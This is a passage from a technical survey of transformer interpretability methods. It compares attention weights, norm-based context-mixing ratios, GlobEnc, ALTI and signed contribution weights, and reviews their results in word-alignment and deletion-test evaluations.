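In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) use such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system uses Gemma-4 E4B, a decoder-only model from Google. It holds back a drafted word if the attention for that word peaks on a part of the source that is not yet reliably available. To find suitable heads, Fuxa and Macháček had GPT-5-mini align a set of sentence pairs, then measured how often each head's most-attended source token was the aligned one. For English to German, the best eight heads together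 were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all 336 heads. For English to Chinese, the figures were 93.5% and 65.8%.

These accuracies can't be compared with the error rates above, but they again suggest that choosing where to look matters more than choosing the measure. The method uses only queries and keys, not value vectors or their norms. It also uses only the source tokens, although in a set of diagnostic prompts these received 17% of the attention, while other parts of the prompt received 81%. This restriction has much the same effect as masking the end token in the older models.

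However, more accurate alignment did not produce better translations. The system scored 0.885 on an automatic measure of quality with all 336 heads and 0.879 with the best eight, though it ran faster with fewer heads.

Other studies test attention heads by disabling them. *Translation Heads* (2026) identifies one group of heads that mainly determines the target language and another that preserves meaning, and disabling either group causes the corresponding failure. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that translation suffers when crucial heads are disabled, and some of those heads concentrate on source tokens. These effects are better evidence that the model uses a head than the head's agreement with a word alignment.

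For users who only want alignments, specialized tools remain the better option. *TransAlign* (2025) builds an aligner from the encoder of a translation model. The aligner averaged 75.1 in a test on eleven African languages, which used alignments to transfer labels between texts. Two earlier neural aligners averaged 73.7 and 69.2. Statistical methods can still be useful too. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese*, a statistical aligner did better than one based on a multilingual language model that had not been trained on Piedmontese.

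### Does good alignment show a faithful measure?

Alignment is most convincing as a test for names, numbers and other content words. A model that correctly translates "Schüler" as "student" usually has to use information from "Schüler", so a measure that assigns the word no contribution has probably missed it. Li and colleagues also found that alignment errors tend to occur with translation errors, so the alignments they extracted have some connection to what the model does.

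The test is much weaker for words that the model can predict from the target prefix, such as "gentlemen" in "ladies and gentlemen". A human annotator links "gentlemen" to a German word, but after "ladies and" the model can predict it with little help from the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà, who give this example, added a little noise to the source words or to the prefix and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. For "gentlemen", the prefix contributed heavily, and attention went to the end of the source sentence.

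Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that this attention to the final tokens is not a mistake. The residual connection carries the prefix, so putting a large weight on a near-zero value vector lets the prefix dominate. Consistent with this, prepositions and similar words, which depend heavily on context, put more than half of their attention on the final tokens in 49.1% of cases, compared with only 6.8% for numbers. They conclude that cross-attention is well suited to explaining predictions even though it aligns words badly.

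Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The weights are informative here only because we also know that the end token's value vector is close to zero. Without knowing the norm, a reader would mistake that token for an important source of information. They also did not test whether changing the attention to the end token shifts the prediction as their account implies. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) altered attention weights and showed that very different weights can lead to the same translated word.

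If Ferrando and Costa-jussà are right about the end token, a change that lowers AER can make an explanation less faithful. Masking the final tokens improved the alignments by 8.4 points in the output-word setting, but it did so by removing evidence that the model was relying on the prefix. The input-word setting gives the lowest error rates, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà note that it explains the model's output less well, since it concerns a word that the decoder has already received.

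AER can also penalize a measure for detecting a real influence. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the German word "nur" ("only") strongly lowered the probability of "should". A gradient method that ignores the sign of an influence links the two words, which counts as an alignment error because an annotator would never link them. Forced decoding adds another mismatch, because the model may have considered the reference word unlikely. Ding and colleagues advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for methods of this kind, because the alignments are ambiguous. They suggested simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

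In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) compared methods without using human-annotated word links. They computed token scores from a trained translation model, fed them into the attention of a smaller student model, and measured how much the student's translations improved. Raw attention was among the three most helpful methods, along with value zeroing (which removes a token's value vector and measures the change) and one gradient method. But the scores were computed from the same translation that the student had to produce, and attention maps were the easiest for a transformer to reproduce. A method could therefore do well because another transformer can easily use its scores, whether or not they reflect how the first model translated.

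## How much BERT mixes context once residual connections are counted

The norms in the 2020 paper leave out the residual connection, so they can't show how far attention changes a position. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the sum of vectors to the whole attention block, which includes attention, the residual connection around it and the layer normalization that follows. They found that a BERT layer mostly keeps what each position already held.

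### Splitting the attention block

The residual connection only adds one more vector to the sum. For layer normalization, let y be the vector that enters it, written as a sum of parts y_j. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so m(y) = Σ_j m(y_j), and the formula for layer normalization becomes

LN(Σ_j y_j) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, with g(y_j) = (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y) ⊙ γ.

Standard deviations do not add up this way, but the split needs only s(y), the standard deviation the model has already computed from the whole vector.

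Holding s(y) fixed makes the split exact for one input, but removing token j would change s(y) and therefore every other part. The vector g(y_j) is thus token j's part of the output that the model computed, not the effect of deleting the token. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) carried a similar split through all of BERT's normalizations and also warned that the terms are not independent, because the scaling depends on earlier vectors.

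With both steps in place, the block's output at position i has three parts:

- context part: Σ_{j≠i} g( Σ_h α_ij^h f_h(x_j) )
- own-token part: g( Σ_h α_ii^h f_h(x_i) ) + g(x_i)
- bias: β

The own-token part combines the attention that the position pays to itself with the vector from the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues define the context-mixing ratio as

r_i = ‖context part‖ / ( ‖context part‖ + ‖own-token part‖ )

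and ignore β, which belongs to neither side. They add up the vectors from the other tokens before measuring the length, so tokens that pull in opposite directions cancel out.

In a small example, a position has vectors with four entries. All of them average to zero, so centering changes nothing.

| Part | Vector before normalization | Length |
|---|---|---|
| attention to other tokens | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.00 |
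| attention to itself | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 1.41 |
| residual connection | (3, −2, 0, −1) | 3.74 |
| own-token part (last two rows added) | (4, −2, 0, −2) | 4.90 |

For attention alone, the ratio is 2.00 / (2.00 + 1.41), or 59%. With the residual connection, it drops to 2.00 / (2.00 + 4.90), or 29%. The full sum is (5, −1, −1, −3), which has a standard deviation of 3. Layer normalization divides both parts by 3 and multiplies them elementwise by the learned factors γ. If γ is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1), the context part becomes (0.33, 0.17, −0.17, −0.33), with length 0.53, and the own-token part becomes (1.33, −0.33, 0, −0.67), with length 1.53. The ratio is then 0.53 / (0.53 + 1.53), or 26%.

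Dividing by 3 shortened both parts by the same factor, so their ratio did not change. The last drop comes entirely from γ, which halves the two middle entries, where the context part has a larger share of its length than the other part does.

### Five measures of the same model

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for BERT models with 2 to 24 layers, for 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and for two sizes of RoBERTa. RoBERTa is similar to BERT but was trained without the task of judging whether one passage follows another. They mainly used the Wikipedia sequences from the earlier study, with about 12% of the tokens masked. For comparison, they computed the share of context under four narrower measures.

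| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| norms, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| attention weights, half-and-half residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| norms, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| norms, with residual and layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The first figure for BERT-base is less striking than it looks because the sequences average 122 tokens, and a head that spread its attention evenly would give more than 99% of it to other positions. The third figure is half of the first because it uses the assumption in Abnar and Zuidema's rollout that attention and the residual connection always count equally. This measure therefore can never exceed 50%, and the actual size of the residual vector doesn't affect it.

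When the vectors themselves are measured, the context share again falls by more than half, to 18.8%. At that ratio, the context part is less than a quarter as long as the own-token part. Individual positions ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, but the mean was between 18.3% and 18.8% on all four datasets, including one of news sentences that averaged only 21 tokens. Across the 25 retrained models, the mean was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

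The ratio also varies in ways that fit what BERT was trained to do. It tends to be higher in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and later layers, it is 19–30% for the mask token, against 15–20% overall. BERT has to predict a masked word from the surrounding text, whereas at most other positions it only needs to reproduce the word already there. The classification token in the BERT models also takes in a relatively large amount of context in later layers, which Kobayashi and colleagues connect to the task of judging whether two passages belong together.

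They suggest that low ratios could explain why several studies could remove or flatten the learned attention patterns of many heads with little damage. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the heads with the shortest output vectors are the ones a model can do without.

### Why attention adds so little

If attention produced vectors as long as those that bypass it, the ratio would be near 50%. Kobayashi and colleagues propose three reasons why it is much lower.

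The value and output matrices shrink their input. A matrix's singular values, σ_k, are the factors by which it stretches or compresses vectors along different directions. For a random input vector with d entries, the matrix changes its length by an expected factor of about √(Σ σ_k² / d). A matrix with singular values 1.2 and 0.4 would shorten a typical vector to √((1.44 + 0.16) / 2) = 0.89 of its length. To get one rate per layer, Kobayashi and colleagues assumed that all heads use the same attention weights, so that they could add the heads' matrices together.

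The table lists this expansion rate, averaged over layers, and the mean context-mixing ratio. The last column shows the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio.

| Model | Layers | Mixing ratio | Expansion rate | Correlation with frequency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 1.86 | 0.24 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 1.31 | 0.19 |
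| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 0.87 | −0.02 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 0.88 | −0.54 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 0.80 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2% | 1.30 | not computed |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7% | 0.94 | not computed |

Among the BERT models, those with higher expansion rates also have higher ratios. RoBERTa-base doesn't fit this pattern, since its matrices should lengthen a typical vector by 30%, yet its ratio is lower than BERT-base's. The estimate assumes random inputs, but the vectors inside a trained model may lie mostly in directions that the matrices compress. Even for BERT-base, the expansion rate has too small an effect to be the main cause of the low ratio. A rate of 0.88 would by itself lower the ratio only from 50% to about 47%.

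Another reason is that, as the 2020 study found, heads put much of their weight on tokens with short transformed vectors, so a large part of the weighted average is close to zero. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also shortens the result, and the expansion rate does not account for this. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes.

The third reason is the learned scaling γ. As in the example, it must account for nearly all of layer normalization's effect, because the division affects both parts equally. The scaling lowers the mean from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base and from 19.1% to 14.9% in BERT-large, but barely changes it in RoBERTa-large (19.8% to 19.7%).

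In BERT-base, common words take in more context than rare ones, which keep more of their own content. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this to the old practice of giving common words less weight when summarizing a text. The last column of the table shows that the correlation is stronger in BERT-large, absent in BERT-medium, and opposite in sign in the three smallest models. Even in BERT-base it varies with the training run, averaging −0.36 over the 25 retrained copies. Kobayashi and colleagues think that only large models have the capacity to learn this behavior. That is possible, but six models that differ in depth, width and number of heads are not enough to establish it.

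### What the residual vector already contains

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object to the conclusion that BERT mostly preserves tokens instead of mixing them. The mixing ratio counts the whole residual vector as the position's own, but after the first layer this vector already contains context from earlier layers. If a position took in a lot from other positions in layer 1 and nothing in layer 2, its ratio in layer 2 would be zero, even though its vector would still contain the context from layer 1.

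The objection is correct, and other measurements suggest that vectors accumulate a lot of context across layers. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT-base. The median contribution of a position's own input token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Mickus and colleagues measured projections instead and found that the original input vector accounts for only 0.045 of the final vector.

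Neither figure directly corrects the ratio. Brunner and colleagues' estimate is already far from the ratio after one layer, where the residual vector contains no context from earlier layers. They added up a separate magnitude for each token, with an average of 58 tokens, and these magnitudes cannot cancel, while the ratio uses the length of one combined vector. Mickus and colleagues assign everything the feed-forward blocks produce to a separate term, even when it derives from the position's own word. A word can also still be recoverable when its contribution is small. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the input tokens from BERT's last layer, and it picked the right token from the sentence 93% of the time.

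The ratio is best read as how much a single attention block adds from other positions compared with what it passes on, and these additions accumulate across layers. If every layer of BERT-base kept 81.2% of a position's content and took the rest from elsewhere, only about 8% (0.812^12) would have stayed at the same position through all 12 layers. This calculation is rough, because it treats vector lengths as proportions and ignores the feed-forward blocks, but it shows that a low ratio in each layer is compatible with heavy mixing overall. Accumulation may also explain why the deeper BERT models can work with lower ratios, since BERT-tiny has only two layers in which to mix in context.

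Rollout's half-and-half assumption has a large effect on the same calculation. With 48.6% mixing in every layer, the part that never left its position would be 0.03% instead of 8%. We cannot determine from the ratio how much context a BERT vector contains, but it is strong evidence against giving attention and the residual connection equal weight.

### GlobEnc

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, turned the split into a score for the whole model. Their method follows each token's part of the attention block's output, z_ij, to the end of the layer. The second residual connection carries this part past the feed-forward block unchanged. The second layer normalization splits in the same way as the first, with its own learned factors. The length of the resulting vector is token j's score for position i. GlobEnc multiplies the layers' score matrices together, as in rollout,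 but doesn't add an identity matrix, because the scores already include the residual connections.

The method leaves out what the feed-forward block adds because the block's nonlinear function prevents an exact split. The block affects the result only indirectly, through the standard deviation in the second normalization. This omission is partly justified, since Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that in most layers of BERT the second residual connection carries vectors more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. But small feed-forward additions also accumulate, and in Mickus and colleagues' split they together account for 0.4 or more of BERT's vectors in most layers.

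Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and took each input token's score for the classification token in the last layer. They compared these scores with gradient×input, which multiplies each input vector by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table gives average rank correlations for the methods, all of which use rollout.

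| What the scores include | Movie-review sentiment | Inference between sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| weights, half-and-half residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| norms, half-and-half residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| norms, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
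| the same plus first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| the same plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

For the third row, Modarressi and colleagues kept the attention weights but used GlobEnc's vectors to compute the mixing ratio between attention and the residual connection. This raised every correlation by at least 0.3 over the half-and-half version. When norms were used instead of attention weights, replacing the half-and-half assumption with the actual residual vector also raised the correlations on all three tasks, but by less (0.18 to 0.25). Including the second normalization matters mainly because it reverses the drop in correlation caused by including only the first.

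That damage is surprising, because the first normalization is part of the model and its output can be split exactly among the tokens. Modarressi and colleagues speculate that the problem comes from a few entries where the learned factors are extreme, which fits the size of the drop. Where one normalization has an unusually large factor, the other tends to have an unusually small one. Suppose two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the first normalization multiplies the first entry by 5. The lengths are now 5 and 2, so the order has reversed. If the second normalization multiplies the same entry by 0.2, the lengths return to 1 and 2. A measure taken between the two steps would include the distortion but not its correction, though in BERT the factors cancel only in part.

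BERT-base's context-mixing ratio of 18.8% is measured right after the first normalization. Given this finding, part of its difference from the 22.3% without normalization may disappear by the end of the layer.

The pattern was the same in BERT-large, where GlobEnc's correlations were 0.76 to 0.83, and in ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training task, where they were 0.47 to 0.68. Combining the layers with rollout was essential. On movie reviews, it raised the correlation with gradient×input to 0.77, from 0.41 for the last layer's scores alone. GlobEnc is also fast. Computing scores for 256 reviews with all the methods in the table took 5 seconds, compared with about two hours for token-to-token gradients in every layer.

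These tests are weak because they use gradient×input as the reference. It is itself an explanation method, and Mohebbi and colleagues point out that gradient methods often disagree with one another. They ran a test that does not depend on gradients, using sentences in which one word determines whether a masked word should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct form fell. The correlation between these drops and GlobEnc's scores was −0.01 in the pre-trained BERT and −0.09 after fine-tuning, no better than random scores. Gradient×input did only slightly better, at 0.11 and 0.16. A high correlation with gradient×input is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, at least on this task.

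GlobEnc did better in deletion tests on classifiers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) reports comprehensiveness scores for BERT on movie-review sentiment of 0.174 for GlobEnc, 0.074 for rollout over attention weights and 0.199 for gradient×input. The paper's own method, ALTI, scored 0.317 using the same split of the attention block but a different contribution metric.

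## ALTI and the choice of a contribution metric

ALTI and GlobEnc differ mainly in their contribution metric, so the gap between their scores suggests that this choice matters. Choosing a good metric is hard because vectors can cancel, so one vector in a sum can be longer than the sum itself.

Suppose three tokens add the vectors a, b and c to a position, and the output is their sum, (2, 1).

| Vector added | Length | Share of summed lengths | ALTI score | Projection onto output |
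|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (3, 0) | 3 | 47% | 1/3 | 1.2 |
| b = (−2, 0) | 2 | 31% | 0 | −0.8 |
| c = (1, 1) | 1.41 | 22% | 2/3 | 0.6 |

The three metrics rank the same vectors differently. Length ranks b above c. ALTI ranks c first and assigns b zero contribution. Under projection, a's contribution exceeds the whole output, and b's negative contribution cancels much of it.

### How ALTI works

ALTI stands for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on BERT and two similar encoders. Let y_i be the attention block's output at position i, and let T_ij be the part of y_i that comes from token j, including the residual connection and layer normalization. ALTI computes its scores as follows.

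1. It measures the Manhattan distance between each part and the output, d_ij = ‖y_i − T_ij‖₁, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.
2. It subtracts this distance from ‖y_i‖₁, the distance between the output and the zero vector, and sets negative results to zero: p_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij). A token therefore scores only if its vector is closer to the output than a vector of zeros would be.
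3. It divides by the total, c_ij = p_ij / Σ_k p_ik, so that the scores at each position sum to 1.
4. It combines the layers as GlobEnc does, by multiplying their score matrices.

In the example, ‖y‖₁ is 2 + 1 = 3. The distances of a, b and c from the output are 2, 5 and 1, so subtracting them from 3 gives 1, −2 and 2. The cut-off turns −2 into 0, and dividing by the total of 3 gives 1/3, 0 and 2/3.

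The distance d_ij is also the size of what would remain of the output without token j's vector, because subtracting one part leaves the sum of the others. The output would be (1, 0) without c, (−1, 1) without a, and (4, 1) without b. The last is longer than the original output. ALTI gives the highest score to the token whose absence would leave the shortest vector.

Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for replacing the norm. One is that the outputs of BERT's attention blocks all point in similar directions, while the parts that make them up are spread much more widely, especially in the early layers. A part's direction therefore contains information that its length does not about whether it helps to form the output.

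The other reason is that a few entries in these vectors have extremely large values. The Euclidean norm squares every entry, which magnifies the effect of the large ones. Suppose a part differs from the output by 0.1 in 767 entries and by 5 in one. That single entry makes up 77% of the squared Euclidean distance, but only 6% of the Manhattan distance.

### Deletion tests and the effect of the metric

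Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with other methods on three kinds of reviews and on subject–verb agreement, where the model predicts whether a masked verb is singular or plural. The strongest of these other methods included integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for BERT; higher scores are better.

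| Method | Movie-review sentences (SST-2) | Full movie reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.372 |
| integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.111 | 0.315 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.118 | 0.251 |
| attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.108 |

ALTI also did best on sufficiency for SST-2, where lower is better. It scored 0.044, against 0.084 for integrated gradients, 0.125 for GlobEnc and 0.270 for rollout. The pattern held for RoBERTa and for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. ALTI's score on Yelp is uncertain, because the table lists it as 0.255 and a second table in the same paper lists it as 0.221. Both values are much better than the other methods' scores.

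To test how much the metric matters, Ferrando and colleagues kept the split and the rollout and changed only how they scored each vector. On SST-2, BERT's comprehensiveness was 0.134 with norms and 0.300 with Euclidean distance to the output. Distance did better than norms on both tests for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance raised the BERT score only slightly, to 0.317. It helped more in RoBERTa, where comprehensiveness on full movie reviews rose from 0.203 to 0.266. Most of ALTI's advantage over norms thus comes from using the distance to the output. Manhattan distance's protection against extreme entries adds a smaller gain that depends on the model.

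This is strong evidence that the metric matters, but it does not show that orientation alone explains the difference. Changing from norms to distances also introduces the cut-off at zero, which removes some tokens from a position's scores, and Ferrando and colleagues did not test the cut-off separately. The norm version also measures contributions right after the first layer normalization, where Modarressi and colleagues had found that norms give distorted results. GlobEnc avoids that problem by including the second normalization, but still scored far below ALTI. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference.

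Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, independently tested six measures on a different sentiment model, based on RoBERTa. They found that ALTI and two versions of DecompX, a later method that includes the feed-forward blocks, were the most faithful. The other measures included rollout and gradient×input, but not GlobEnc. They also found that ALTI and DecompX were too slow or needed too much memory for long texts.

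Ferreira and colleagues' main experiment shows how a single-layer measure can mislead. They trained classifiers to make top-layer attention match the words people marked as evidence. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, top-layer attention's agreement with the human markings rose from 35.6 to 78.6. ALTI's agreement rose only from 59.0 to 64.5, and that of other measures hardly changed. They conclude that the model had learned to produce convincing attention weights in the top layer without relying much more on the marked words.

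ALTI's scores do change when training affects the whole model. When Ferreira and colleagues forced rollout scores to match the markings, ALTI's agreement rose to 87.9, but the classifier's test F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

All of these faithfulness results depend on deletion tests, which can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65 on one dataset, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Nobody has suggested that ALTI's scores were inflated this way, but the result shows that a high score can reflect how a model treats shortened texts more than the quality of an explanation.

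### Do retrained models get the same explanation?

Ferrando and colleagues also fine-tuned ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. They argue that a good method should explain such models in nearly the same way, since the models make nearly the same predictions. For every pair of models, they took the top 25% of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. If a sentence has 20 tokens and the two lists of five share four, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. ALTI's explanations agreed more closely across models than those of the gradient methods, and rank correlations over all tokens gave the same result.

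Stability is useful, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that always picked the first five words would get a perfect stability score. Two models can also reach the same answer in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different explanations.

The vectors can differ a lot between training runs. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, split the vectors of translation decoders into parts from the source, the target prefix and the biases, then measured each part's length relative to the whole vector and its cosine with that vector. Three Russian–English models trained from different seeds sometimes differed more from one another than from models trained on other sets of languages. ALTI's rankings can still be stable, because they depend on how the parts compare within one model. But a raw length or cosine from a single model may not apply to a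 retrained copy.

### Projection and contribution weights

ALTI never gives a negative score, so it cannot show how strongly a token works against the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose a signed alternative in *Contribution Weights*. Let o_i be the output of a layer's attention heads at position i. The contribution weight of token j through one head is

c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖²

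where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If a token's vector equals the whole output, the weight is 1. If the vector is perpendicular to the output, the weight is 0, and if it points the opposite way, the weight is negative. Because the dot product distributes over addition, the weights of all tokens and heads sum to exactly 1 without any further adjustment.

The formula can also be written as a product of three factors:

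c_ij = α_ij × ( ‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖ ) × cos(o_i, f(x_j)).

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the transformed value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Norm-weighted attention leaves out the cosine. In the example, vector a is 1.34 times as long as the output and has a cosine of 0.89 with it, so their product is about 1.2.

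Mickus and colleagues had used the same normalized dot product in 2022 to measure how much BERT's components contribute to its vectors. Since the shares must sum to 1, Mickus and colleagues could also give a share to the biases, which made up as much as 23% of the final vector. ALTI compares each token with an output that includes the biases, but gives all the credit to the tokens.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their metric on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each head of each layer, they ranked tokens by their average score over all later positions. They then set the transformed value vectors of the highest or lowest tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They compared four measures:

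- the attention weight, α
- norm-weighted attention, ‖α f(x)‖
- norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute contribution weight, |c|

On mathematics word problems, contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate. Raw attention did worst, multiplying it by the norm helped, and including direction helped most. The ranking was largely the same on educational web text. In Llama 3.1 8B, contribution weights also allowed more low-ranked tokens to be removed before accuracy fell on several question-answering and reasoning tasks.

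These results support using direction as well as length. However, Cunningham and Muça Cirone took the absolute value of each weight, treating −0.8 as equal in importance to 0.8, so their tests do not show whether the sign is meaningful, even though it is the main thing that projection adds. They also did not compare projection with ALTI's distance, which already takes direction into account. Ferrando and colleagues did not test projection either, so the two papers do not show whether projection or ALTI's distance is more faithful.

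The main runs also exclude attention sinks, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone identify by their near-perfect alignment with the first token. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens that raw attention ranked highest made the models collapse immediately. They interpret this as a failure of attention, because the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. But a ranking scores higher on comprehensiveness when removing its top tokens causes a larger loss, so by this test the ranking correctly put tokens the model needed at the top. The main results are best read as showing which measure ranks *ordinary* tokens well.

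Cunningham and Muça Cirone also calculated how much of the variance in contribution weights each factor explains. For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone explains 45%, attention times relative norm explains 58%, and attention times cosine explains 83%. Adding direction therefore explains much more of the variance than adding length, mainly because the relative norm varies less in ways that affect the product. These figures describe the make-up of the metric and do not test its faithfulness. The contribution weight is defined as the product of the three factors, so the percentages could be the same even if the metric were misleading.

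### Sign, additivity, cancellation and overshoot

The metrics differ most clearly when parts oppose one another or are longer than the output. The table shows the vectors a, b and c again, along with two new cases.

| Case | Norm | ALTI | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, which opposes the output | 31% | 0 | −0.8 |
| b and c scored separately, then added | 53% | 2/3 | −0.2 |
| b and c added first, then scored | 32% | 0 | −0.2 |
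| two extra parts that cancel, (5, 0) and (−5, 0) | 30% each | 0 each | 2 and −2 |
| a part equal to twice the output | twice the output's length | 0 | 2 |

Only projection gives contributions a sign, so only projection distinguishes a token that opposes the output from one that has no effect on it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticize ALTI's distance for failing to separate vectors that reinforce the output from those that oppose it. This is only partly fair, because the cut-off gives opposing vectors a score of zero, but ALTI doesn't measure how strongly they oppose the output.

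The sign shows a token's effect on one layer's vector, which may not match its effect on the prediction. In a negative review, "good" could push the classification token's vector in the output's direction and still lower the probability of the negative class. To measure the effect on the prediction, a method must also trace the vector to the logits. ALTI stops before the classifier, so it gives the same scores for every class.

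Projection is additive, so it gives the same total however the vectors are grouped. In a transformer, one can therefore add up the weights over heads, the pieces of a word or a whole sentence. Norms are not additive, because opposing vectors become shorter when combined. ALTI's scores can change even more. For example, b and c together receive two thirds of the credit when scored separately, but none when merged into (−1, 1). ALTI's scores sum to 1 only because the method divides them by their total.

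When two long vectors cancel completely, the norm gives both large scores, ALTI gives both a score of zero, and projection gives them equal and opposite weights. If the output is short, the projection weights can be very large because the formula divides by the output's squared length. Taking their absolute values makes both tokens look important, much as the norm does.

Whether vectors that cancel each other should count as contributions depends on what one wants to know. They have no net effect on the output, but removing one of them would change the output by that vector's full length. Removing a vector perpendicular to the output would also change it by the vector's full length, even though the vector's projection onto the output is zero. For example, if (0, 3) and (0, −3) cancel in a sum of (2, 0), both have a projection of zero, but removing (0, 3) would turn the output into (2, −3).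 The norm is therefore a better measure than the projection of how far removing a vector would move the output.

ALTI underrates a part that points in the same direction as the output but is longer. As the part grows, its score before normalization rises until the part is as long as the output, then falls, reaching zero when the part is twice as long. In the original example, a scores less than c because its first entry is 3 and the output's is only 2. The formula can also be undefined. If the only parts are (3, 0) and (−2, 0), the output is (1, 0), and both parts are so far from it that they score zero. Normalizing the scores then means dividing zero by zero.

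Overshooting is probably rare for most tokens in BERT, because the residual connection makes the output long compared with what any one other token adds. When no entry overshoots, ALTI's score before the cut-off and division is the total size of the part's entries whose sign matches the output's, minus the total size of those whose sign doesn't. This is very close to projection, which differs mainly by giving more weight to entries where the output is large. That weighting again makes projection sensitive to extreme values.

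For the Euclidean version, one equation connects all three metrics. If r is a part's length relative to the output and c is its projection weight, then

distance² = ‖y‖² × (1 − 2c + r²).

A larger projection brings the part closer to the output, while extra length moves it away, so a part passes ALTI's cut-off only if r² is less than 2c. If its cosine with the output is 0.1, the part must be less than a fifth as long as the output. Euclidean ALTI thus favors tokens that add to the output without adding much in other directions.

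Projection is the clearest choice for measuring contributions within a single layer, where sign and additivity matter most, but it is harder to extend across several layers. ALTI's scores are never negative and sum to 1, so rollout can treat them as shares passed along a path. With signed weights, two links of −0.5 would multiply to a positive contribution of 0.25, which has no clear meaning as a share. Cunningham and Muça Cirone do not combine their weights across layers.

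### ALTI's distance in language models

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applied ALTI's distance to language models that generate text. The method starts from the vector that predicts the next word and works backward. At each step it scores every vector in the sum, including the residual vector, the output of the feed-forward block and each token's contribution through each head. It keeps only connections that score above a threshold, such as 0.03.

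In GPT-2 Small, the routes contained attention heads that earlier work had found by activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with ones from another prompt and measures the effect on the prediction. They also contained several heads that were active for almost any prompt. Finding the routes took 5 seconds for 50 examples, versus 8 minutes for an automated patching method. The agreement with patching is evidence that the distance can pick out heads that affect a prediction, but it comes from a small model and two simple tasks.

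Results for input tokens are much worse. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran deletion tests on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, replacing the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. They measured the average probability of the correct next word when only the top tokens remained, then subtracted its average probability when the top tokens were removed. The table shows this difference in percentage points, where higher is better.

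| Ranking | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| information flow routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |

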